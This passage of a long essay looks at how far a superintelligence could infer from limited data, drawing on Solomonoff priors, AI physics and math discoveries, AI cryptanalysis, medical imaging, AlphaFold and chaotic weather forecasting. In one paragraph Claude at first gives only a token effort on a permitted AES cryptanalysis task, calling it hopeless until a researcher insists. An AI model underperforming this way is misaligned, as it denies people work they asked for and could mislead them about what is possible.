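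We can learn even less from the motion in three frames than this reply suggests. The simplest description of a fall requires the starting position, the starting speed and the acceleration. Three positions are just enough to calculate these, which leaves no data for checking that the acceleration is constant. At 30 frames a second, with an error of 1 mm in each position, the estimated acceleration will also typically be off by 2.2 m/s², more than a fifth of the true value.

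To tell Einstein's theory from Newton's, the reasoner would need far more precision. Near the Earth's surface, relativity makes gravity stronger than Newton's formula does by a fraction of about

GM / (rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the mass and radius of the Earth, and c is the speed of light. That is 7 parts in 10 billion. Suppose first that the agent somehow knows exactly what acceleration each theory predicts. Over a fall of 1 meter the predictions differ by 0.7 nanometers, and an error of 1 mm is 1.4 million times as large. It takes the square of that number, about 2 trillion independent measurements, to average the error down to the size of the difference. To gain one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds on the true theory, takes about 2.8 trillion on average. At one fall per second this would take 90,000 years.

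In reality, the agent has to estimate the acceleration from the falls themselves, and adjusting that estimate can remove almost all of the difference between the theories. Raising the Newtonian estimate by 7 parts in 10 billion is enough, which is about how much gravity changes if the whole experiment is moved 2 mm up or down. The theories then still disagree by roughly one part in 10¹⁶, but detecting that with the same camera would take more than 10²⁵ falls, so they are observationally equivalent for anyone who has only a webcam and falling apples.

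### How much the prior does

The best answer to titotal is that a mind can consider a theory without having any special evidence for it, let alone confirming it. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be "under direct consideration". titotal replies that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the frames give the mind usable knowledge.

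Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true of a Solomonoff reasoner, which, before it sees the first frame, already gives some weight to every theory that a program can express. The claim is interesting only if relativity has enough weight to affect what the mind does, or if a mind that could physically exist would think of relativity so early.

How much weight it has depends almost entirely on the prior. When two theories predict the same frames, their odds stay where they started, and in Solomonoff's scheme the starting odds depend on the lengths of the programs. The last column here makes the generous assumption that the agent knows the acceleration each theory predicts:

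| Length of relativity's program compared with Newton's | Probability of relativity, if these are the only two theories | Falls needed to bring the odds to even, if relativity is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | None |
| The same | 50% | None |
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% | 28 trillion |
| 100 bits longer | About 1 in 10³⁰ | 280 trillion |

Ten bits is slightly more than one character of ordinary text, but it counts as much as dropping an apple once a second for nearly a million years.

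Nobody knows which program is shorter. Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write down and calculate with, and titotal finds it hard to believe that relativity could be simpler for a mind that has seen three pictures. Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that this comparison doesn't count the symbols needed to describe flat space. They say Einstein's equation might look just as short to a mind as familiar with curved geometry as we are with flat. They add that a law's length is different from the work of applying it, so a mind that believed in relativity could still use Newton's formulas for apples, as engineers do.

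The comparison also depends on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which stops mattering with enough data. But if the translator is 1,000 bits long, the choice of language can change the odds between two theories by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and three frames may contain nothing to correct this.

Newton's and Einstein's theories also compete with a much simpler program, in which things just accelerate downwards at a constant rate. It predicts the apple's path equally well. To beat it, a deeper theory has to explain something else in the picture, and the defenders suggest several possibilities. The colored fringes that a lens produces are a clue to the nature of light, and the theory of light led Einstein to relativity. Explaining why an apple is solid requires chemistry, which can't be derived from Newton's laws alone. The laws must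 also allow somebody who makes cameras to exist. titotal objects that three color readings per pixel contain much less information than a spectrum, and that a computer-generated apple needs no chemistry. The defenders can answer that whoever generated it must live in some world with laws of its own.

These clues are real, but using each one takes a longer program, so it must improve the predictions enough to make up for the added length. To predict a video, a program must state the laws and also say that there is a camera, where it points and what is in front of it. That part may be much longer than the laws, and Solomonoff's prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit, whichever part the bit belongs to. A false theory could therefore come out more probable than the true one if it needs less description to get from its laws to the pixels. Deep theories do better when the data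 are varied, because the same few laws then help to predict many different things.

One of the rival explanations even helps Yudkowsky's case. Einstein realized that people in a closed box can't tell whether the box is resting on a planet or accelerating through empty space, and he built general relativity on this idea. A mind that saw a heavy and a light apple fall together might wonder early on whether gravity is an ordinary force.

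The modest version of the claim therefore holds. A mind that had already explored enough mathematics could have general relativity on its list of hypotheses by the third frame, although the apple would have had very little to do with it. The larger claim, that people fall far short of the theoretical limit, is very likely true and doesn't depend on the apple. But the limit assumes a search that no machine can carry out, so we can't infer from the gap between Einstein and the limit how much of it a real machine could close.

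### Tests with planets

Experiments can test whether real machines recover known laws from data. Deccan Herald describes an early success by the physicist Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu. They generated data from 100 equations in a physics textbook, and their system recovered all 100. But they had designed the system to look for formulas, and the data already consisted of the right quantities.

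Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a general-purpose network would discover Newton's law without such help. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and asked it to predict the force elsewhere, which should be easy for a network that has learned to predict orbits using Newton's law.

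The researchers used a program that searches for simple equations to find the law implied by the network's answers. In five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, all wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they ran the same test on a simple comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses, they got Newton's law all five times.

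The network's failure looks like a cognitive limit, but the comparison model also had better data. In the main simulation, a planet's own mass has practically no effect on its path, so nobody could infer the mass from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by supplying two force readings from each test system. They also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the orbits. Even then, the network implied a law in which force falls off exponentially with distance, so missing data can't explain the whole failure.

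They also tested three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the values at the other positions. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so the experiment tested whether they would recognize that it applied. The experiment was small, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

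Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced the transformer's failure to the assumptions built into it. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were near each other. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to them during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. This network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton.

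The network switched from Kepler's approach to Newton's when it could see only the planet's last two positions instead of the last 100. Two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to apply Newton's law but not to fit an ellipse. The force could then be read from the network's internal activity almost exactly (R² = 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network that saw 100 positions).

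Restricting the network in this way hid most of the data and led to Newton's law, so it worked like a better prior. But the network that fitted ellipses predicted the planets more accurately, because a fit to a long stretch of orbit is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for accuracy alone would therefore not have favored Newton's law. Liu and colleagues also point out that the network never output the law, and that they found the force inside it only because they already had the concept.

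### Models that have read only old books

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a harder test, which was to train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity. We know a human mind could do this from roughly the same starting point, because Einstein completed the theory in 1915.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget later events does not reliably remove its knowledge of them, especially when that knowledge is indirectly connected with the question. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. The largest in early 2026 was talkie. According to *Introducing talkie*, it has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) from text published before 1931.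 Its makers avoided using modern AI to scan the pages because it can insert modern facts into old text.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes the first results. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and told it about observations that the physics of the time could not explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it didn't develop this idea. It usually failed, imitating the language of old physics books without following the physics. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, but it did not arrive at general relativity.

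Collections of old texts can also contain later knowledge. 张 reports that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly, because archives get some dates wrong. The leak seems to be limited. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured the log loss of several models in bits per byte of text. The loss for talkie's basic version was 1.14 on text from before its cutoff and 1.61 on later text, an increase of 41%. A modern model shows about the same increase on text written after its own cutoff. Still, anyone who claimed that such a model had rediscovered relativity would have to show that no misdated text in its training data had revealed the answer.

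The models' failures so far tell us little about how much could be inferred from the old evidence. The models are small by current standards, and *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives the basic training data for Hla's model as only 22 billion tokens. Talkie was trained only on English text, while Planck and Einstein published their main discoveries in German. Since people did make these discoveries, limited intelligence explains at least part of the models' failures.

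Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, doubts that larger language models would do better. He argues that Einstein had too few relevant observations to reach general relativity by generalizing from them, so he had to invent new premises and deduce their consequences. Zahavy thinks a language model could manage the deductions but is "structurally incapable" of inventing the premises, which would require an internal simulation of the physical world. If Zahavy is right, Yudkowsky is correct that a great theory can rest on very little data, but language models are not the kind of system that could find it.

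The description "structurally incapable" is hard to reconcile with what AI has since done in mathematics. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the planetary experiments with Vafa, called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. He added that the AI still combined ideas already in the literature and made no leap like Einstein's.

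A proof settles whether a new idea in mathematics works, but a new theory of gravity needs an observation that the old one gets wrong. No video of a falling apple contains such an observation, but the texts available in 1911 do, because astronomers had already published that Mercury's orbit precesses 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian gravity predicts. A model that came up with general relativity could calculate how much extra precession the theory predicts and find that it matches this figure.

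## Patterns people had in front of them and did not see

Astronomers knew for more than fifty years that Mercury strayed from Newton's predictions before Einstein explained why. We can get some idea of how people miss such answers from cases where someone later found the answer in data that others already had.

In mathematics no observation is missing. The axioms and definitions settle most of the questions that mathematicians ask, although the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis. If a conjecture stayed open for decades before someone proved it from those axioms, the limit was cognitive.

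### Proofs nobody had found

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the *local smoothing conjecture*, which is about how waves focus. Imagine a thin shell of sound closing in on its center from all sides. If the shell has a radius of 1 meter and a thickness of 1 millimeter, its energy ends up in a ball about a millimeter across, where the wave is about 1,000 times as strong as it was at the start. But it stays that strong for only about a thousandth of the time it took to get there. For a shell of radius 1 and thickness δ in n dimensions,

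strength at the focus ≈ δ^(−(n−1)/2), for a time of about δ

Roughly, the conjecture is that however the waves are arranged, the most extreme focusing is always brief, so the average over time is much milder than the worst moment.

The conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about shapes that contain a needle of length 1 pointing in every direction. Such a shape can have zero volume if the needles have no width, but it must have some volume if they have width w. The Kakeya conjecture says that as w shrinks, the smallest possible volume shrinks more slowly than any fixed positive power of w, in any number of dimensions.

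Mathematicians had proved the local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures only in some dimensions. 杨 (2026) recounts in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and that Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model proved local smoothing in every dimension, and with it the Kakeya conjecture. A Lean version of the proof followed the next day. According to 杨, the key to the proof is a new auxiliary equation that the model constructed.

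In 35 years nobody had thought of that equation. People can now read it and work with it, so it was within their reach, but understanding the whole proof will take longer. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to study them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in some 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable paper.

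Some of these problems needed far more thinking than others. OpenAI released several hundred other results on October 6, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that they took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each. For the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the company used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

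Some of the new proofs seem to have needed little beyond known methods. The *permanent* of an n-by-n table of numbers is what you get if you choose one number from each row and column in every possible way, multiply the numbers in each choice, and add the products. For decades nobody had proved that calculating it takes more than about n² steps, the number needed just to read the table. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model proved that it takes at least about n² log log n steps.

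Readers commenting on *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, pointed out that the proof applies a technique from the 1980s. One thought that an expert asked for such a bound would have tried that technique first and probably reached a similar result. Aaronson replied that this made it even stranger that nobody had improved the bound sooner, since the problem was very famous. Perhaps experts were aiming at much stronger results and saw little point in a small improvement. If so, they missed it because they put their effort elsewhere, and they could have found it without being more intelligent.

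People can also miss an answer because they never asked the question. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves short programs, to study the ways of reordering a deck of cards. They wanted pairs of orderings that maximized a certain measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines, which shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of 2. By studying those five lines, the mathematicians found that the orderings between such a pair formed a cube in many dimensions. One of them, Geordie Williamson, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

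### One step away from an attack

The designers of a cryptographic scheme usually publish everything about it except the keys, so anyone looking for a weakness in the design already has the data. A recent example is HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK is meant to resist quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute.

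HAWK's security depended on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK starts from a simple lattice and disguises it with a secret transformation, which an attacker has to recover. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make this much easier by letting the attacker work in about half as many dimensions. Nobody had found a symmetry that an attacker could use, and according to The Hacker News (2026), the two said their result did not affect HAWK at the time.

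Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK by June 2026, when Anthropic showed it to HAWK's designers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes about 60 hours of work by several copies of the model, which cost about $100,000. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on things like keeping track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

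For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target, the estimated number of steps needed to find the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The versions meant for real use remained impractical to break, but they were much weaker than their designers had thought, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition.

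The reviewers had clearly missed something in the published design, though perhaps not by much. The cryptographer Green (2026) observes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. Van Gent says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. The case is good evidence that experts can review a design for years without overcoming a cognitive limit, but weaker evidence that the model could see something people could not.

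### Facts that nobody had put together

Sometimes people miss a pattern because nobody has connected two sets of published findings. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, was reading about Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. Medical papers reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped too easily. Papers on diet reported that fish oil thinned blood, made platelets less likely to clump and helped blood vessels relax. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and Swanson could find nobody who had suggested fish oil as a treatment. He called this kind of unnoticed connection *undiscovered public knowledge*.

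Doctors tested the idea in a trial of 32 patients, published in 1989. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, 5 of the 11 who took fish oil no longer had attacks when exposed to cold, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable to fish oil about one time in eight. Those on fish oil could also stand the cold for longer before an attack began, but the trial found no benefit for patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease. Swanson's inference was good, but the papers contained only enough evidence to make the treatment worth trying.

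No one can check every such combination by reading. Ten thousand medical topics form about 50 million pairs, and most have no interesting connection. Language models are well suited to this kind of search. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a well-known list of these problems, replied that the model had only found solutions already in print, according to the website Live in the Future (2026). Still, the model had found ten solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

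### What doctors could not see in their own pictures

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retinas of 284,335 patients. Eye doctors had studied such photographs for decades without knowing how to tell a man's retina from a woman's. Given a photograph of each, the network could pick out the man's about 97% of the time. It also estimated patients' ages with an average error of about three years.

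Later research explained part of this. Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) studied which parts of the photographs a similar network relied on, and listed 14 possible differences between the sexes. Five held up on two new sets of photographs, including longer and more branched blood vessels in men's retinas. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance before the lesson and did much better after it, so the doctors had been able to learn the signs but had not known about them.

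Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. Given chest X-rays from two patients who had reported different races, the networks correctly identified which was which 91% to 99% of the time, even at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. Radiologists know of no way to do this. Differences in weight and disease explained little of the result, and the networks still did well on images so heavily filtered that people could not tell they were X-rays.

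In 2024 William Lotter showed that the way hospitals take and process X-rays influences these predictions, so part of the pattern may come from the equipment rather than patients' bodies. Experts did miss a pattern in the records, but any part of it that comes from the equipment could disappear at a hospital that uses its machines differently.

### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen unfolded a small protein in a test tube and found that it refolded correctly on its own. This meant that, under normal conditions, the sequence of amino acids was enough to fix the shape. But the shape was hard to work out from the sequence, since by one common estimate a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. For half a century biologists usually had to measure each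 shape in a laboratory, which could take years.

The CASP contest has tested methods for predicting protein shapes since 1994. Its organizers give each team the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method was off by 2.8 ångströms. Every team could learn from the same public databases, so most of the difference must have come from DeepMind's better methods and greater computing power.

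By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A newer version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drugs.

### How much of the gain came from more data?

AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. It also compares each protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. These contain clues to the protein's shape, because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

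An unbounded reasoner that knew the laws of physics could in principle calculate a protein's shape from its sequence and a description of its surroundings. It would learn nothing new from the measured structures. AlphaFold used them in place of this calculation, which nobody can carry out. So a machine may need extra data even when the original data contains the answer.

We can separate the two sources of the gain by training the same kind of system on fewer examples. The 2024 paper on OpenFold, a public copy of AlphaFold 2, reported that a version trained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, came close to one trained on all of them. Biologists had measured about that many structures by the end of the 1990s. Nobody could have built AlphaFold in 1999, because the databases of related sequences were much smaller and computers were much less powerful. Still,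 the last 150,000 or so structures seem to have mattered less than the method.

Photographs of the retina give a different answer. Berk and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognize sex from only about 2,500 of them. Given one man's retina and one woman's, it could tell which was which up to 72% of the time, compared with 97% for Poplin's. The two teams used different networks and tests, so the comparison is rough:

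| Who judges | Retinal photographs available to learn from | Correct choice between a man's and a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before the lesson | Thousands, over a career | About 50% |
| Berk's network | About 2,500 | Up to 72% |
| Poplin's network | Photographs of 284,335 patients | 97% |

The first increase, from 50% to 72%, required no more pictures than an experienced doctor has seen, although nobody had asked the doctors to look for this. Much of the second increase probably came from the larger collection of pictures.

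### Is it a cognitive limit to be unable to read everything?

Suppose an archive holds a million labeled photographs and you have looked at none of them. If the test is whether you need to think more or see more, your limit is informational, because you need to see the photographs, even though no one has to make a new observation of the world. At ten seconds each, for eight hours a day, you could look through all of them in about a year. You would remember very little of what you had seen, and from that point your limit would be cognitive.

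Whether Swanson's case shows missing data or limited intelligence depends on whose data we count. Each of his readers lacked half the evidence, but the medical literature as a whole contained all of it. If we ask what a far more capable reasoner could learn from existing evidence, the whole literature counts as data. Readers' inability to take it all in is then a computational limit, since it comes from too little time and memory. OpenAI (2026) similarly lists "reading and digesting enormous literatures" among limits on research that are both cognitive and logistical.

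A machine can find patterns that people missed by searching more data than they have time to look at, even if it has no idea that they lack. In 2025 David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used a neural network to search about 100 million small images from the Hubble telescope's archive for unusual objects. The search took two or three days and found, among other things, 86 new candidates for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them. An astronomer can recognize a likely lens at a glance, but looking at every image for one second would take more than three years nonstop.

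Other archives may contain answers that are harder to recognize. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes thousands of AI agents that took 32 minutes to analyze existing experimental data from millions of mouse brain cells. The agents combined the effects of disrupted genes with published research to suggest biological mechanisms. Scientists still have to test these, so the example shows how quickly AI can analyze old data, but not yet how many unrecognized answers the data held.

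### The searches that found nothing

All these cases come from people who had a success to report. Suppose researchers search 1,000 archives, of which 50 contain an undiscovered pattern. They find 40 of the 50, but also mistakenly see a pattern in 19 (2%) of the other 950. Readers will hear of 59 discoveries, about a third of them false. They may not hear about the 941 searches that found nothing, and could easily conclude that most archives contain patterns people have missed.

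Before the large releases of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI's results in mathematics were "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". But some researchers do publish their failures. Tao and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release gave results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried.

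In mathematics, we can usually tell why the model failed. Apart from questions that the axioms leave open, all 4,000 problems have answers that follow from what everyone already knows, so limited intelligence explains nearly all of the failures. With empirical data, the cause could be missing data or limited intelligence. Poplin's network was very good at recognizing sex but explained only about 13% of the variation in patients' body mass index. The retina may contain little more information about weight than that, or a better network may find more.

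Searchers who expect to find nothing may give up too early. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher, the model at first would not seriously try, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it to keep looking for something new, and some days later it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, the failed search would have looked like evidence that no better attack existed.

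## Chaos and the horizon of weather forecasts

When a search through old records finds nothing, we often can't tell whether the answer was ever there. Weather forecasting is unusual in having a theory of when the data are no longer enough to make a forecast. The theory is about *chaos*, behavior that follows fixed rules but in which small differences grow exponentially, so an error too small to notice eventually ruins the forecast.

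Small differences can grow quickly even under a simple rule, such as repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole-number part. Starting from 0.2, you get 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, then 0.2 again, and the cycle repeats. Starting from 0.201, you get almost the same numbers at first, but the difference doubles at each step. After nine steps, one sequence is at 0.4 and the other at 0.912. Someone who can measure the starting number only to within 0.001 therefore can't predict where it will be nine steps later, even though the rule has no randomness and the arithmetic is easy.

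If errors grow at a rate λ, a starting error δ becomes δe^(λt) after a time t. The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, the largest error you can tolerate, which happens at

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is 0.693 divided by the time it takes an error to double.

Suppose errors double every two days. You know a storm's position to within 50 km and can tolerate an error of 400 km. The error can double three times before it reaches that limit, so the forecast is good for 6 days. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely, to within 50 meters, allows about ten more doublings, which adds about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement, to 5 cm, adds only about 20 more. Each extra bit of information about the position halves the initial error and so adds two days.

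This limit is informational because the starting error is in the data. An unbounded reasoner with perfect equations would have the same horizon. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that if observations can't show which of several states is the true one, we can't tell which of the states that follow will occur. Real forecasters also face a cognitive limit, because their imperfect equations and coarse calculations add new errors along the way.

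### Lorenz's stronger claim

In 1963 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, published the most famous example of chaos, a set of three equations for a greatly simplified flow. In chaos of this kind, better measurements always lengthen the forecast. If errors in the weather always doubled every two days, an error in the position of the air the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ meters) would take 53 doublings to grow to 1,000 km. Someone who could tolerate an error that large could forecast the weather 106 days ahead.

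In 1969 Lorenz argued that more accurate measurements can extend weather forecasts only up to a limit. He proposed that some fluids have a finite prediction horizon "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error" (quoted in Palmer 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). The atmosphere contains storms a thousand kilometers across, clouds within the storms, and eddies within the clouds. Errors in the position and strength of a storm double in about three days, errors in clouds double faster, and errors in small eddies double faster still.

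In Palmer's example, a forecasting office uses a computer model that divides the air into boxes and gives forecasts that are good for 7 days. If the office halves the size of the boxes, errors start in smaller eddies but grow twice as fast, so the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. However many times the office repeats this, the forecast never reaches 14 days.

How much each halving gains depends on how the wind's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, set out the argument. An error in small eddies spoils the eddies twice their size in roughly the time these take to turn over. For the energy pattern that meteorologists measure below about 400 km, this time is proportional to the size of the eddy raised to the power 2/3. Halving the size multiplies the time by 0.63, so the steps add up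 to

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.63) = 2.7

times the longest step. Suppose this pattern held at every size up to 1,000 km and the longest step took five days. Observing everything down to 100 km would then give a forecast of 10.6 days, and observing everything down to 1 km would give 13.4. Perfect knowledge of all the smaller eddies would add about three hours.

At scales above 400 km, energy falls more steeply as scale decreases, and each halving of scale adds about the same amount of time. If this continued at all smaller scales, the times would add up to an infinite forecast horizon.

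The steps do eventually end, because air is slightly viscous, which smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimeter. Below that size, errors again double at a steady rate, but each doubling takes a fraction of a second, so measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only a few seconds. Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng conclude in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* (2024) that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because viscosity damps so small a disturbance. In a reply with the same title, Palmer (2024) called their argument plausible but said that nobody had proved or disproved the effect, and that even single molecules might matter. Forecasters don't need to settle this, because they are unsure about whole clouds, and errors of that size are enough to produce a horizon of about two weeks.

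The best evidence for the horizon comes from simulations. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a physics-based model several times from slightly different states, with the uncertainty in the starting data cut to a thousandth of today's level. The model's grid cells were 2.5 km wide, small enough to represent large thunderclouds. Within 12 hours, the energy in the wind differences between the runs had grown about 100,000-fold, mostly where it was raining. The growth then slowed to about one doubling a day as the differences spread to larger weather systems.

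With a coarser version of the model, they tried ten sizes of starting error. As the error shrank to about a tenth of today's level, the forecast horizon lengthened steadily, as the formula for T predicts. Below that, each further reduction added less time, and the horizon leveled off at 12 to 13 days for the cutoff they had chosen for forecast error.

### A low ceiling for any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling for any intelligence. People play tic-tac-toe about as well as any mind could because the game is easy. A superintelligence might also do little better than people at predicting chaotic systems, in this case because the task is too hard for anyone. Its instruments would still have finite precision, its calculations would still involve rounding, and outside forces would still disturb the system. Reducing these errors would let it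 predict further ahead, but the extra time grows only with the logarithm of the improvement.

They add that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than us at finding them. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Some systems don't allow even statistical predictions, because their statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

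Heninger and Johnson's most important example is the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. If chaos amplifies uncertainty from atoms up to decisions, no intelligence could reliably predict some human actions. But errors might die out at some stage in between. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behavior inherently unpredictable, but say the question is at least partly unsolved. If they are right, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, and copying a brain onto a computer might be far harder than many expect, or impossible.

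I think the argument is right that prediction has a limit, but we can't tell how strict that limit is from chaos alone. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to double, so astronomers can still predict eclipses. To find the limit for a brain, we would need to know how fast errors grow in it and whether they affect the behavior in question, since a person whose neurons are chaotic may still have coffee at eight every morning.

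### Month-long forecasts made with hindsight

Scientists disagree about how far ahead even the weather can be predicted, though they have studied the limits of prediction more there than in any other field. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025, revised June 2026), Vonich and Hakim report skillful forecasts at twice the usual limit.

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather. Their version forecasts in six-hour steps on a grid with points about 110 km apart. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can calculate how changing any number in the starting state would affect the forecast's error days later. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. They began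 with two-day forecasts and gradually lengthened them to 14 days.

They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, a year that was not in GraphCast's training data. Ten days ahead, the average squared error fell by 86%, which makes the typical error about 63% smaller. Every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the start times, they continued the adjustment to 32 days. By a common standard, these forecasts were useful for 27.5 days, and they still had detectable skill on day 33.

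The adjustments were about as large as the errors that meteorologists expect in their estimates of the state of the atmosphere. On average, they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of this flow, so some of the adjustments probably corrected real errors.

Vonich and Hakim therefore suggest that errors in small eddies may affect large weather systems only weakly. If so, the atmosphere could be predictable at large scales for a month or more, if we knew its starting state well enough. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) gives some earlier theoretical support for this. It argued that in two-dimensional flow, the interaction of very many motions can make the largest ones more predictable.

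### Three reasons for doubt

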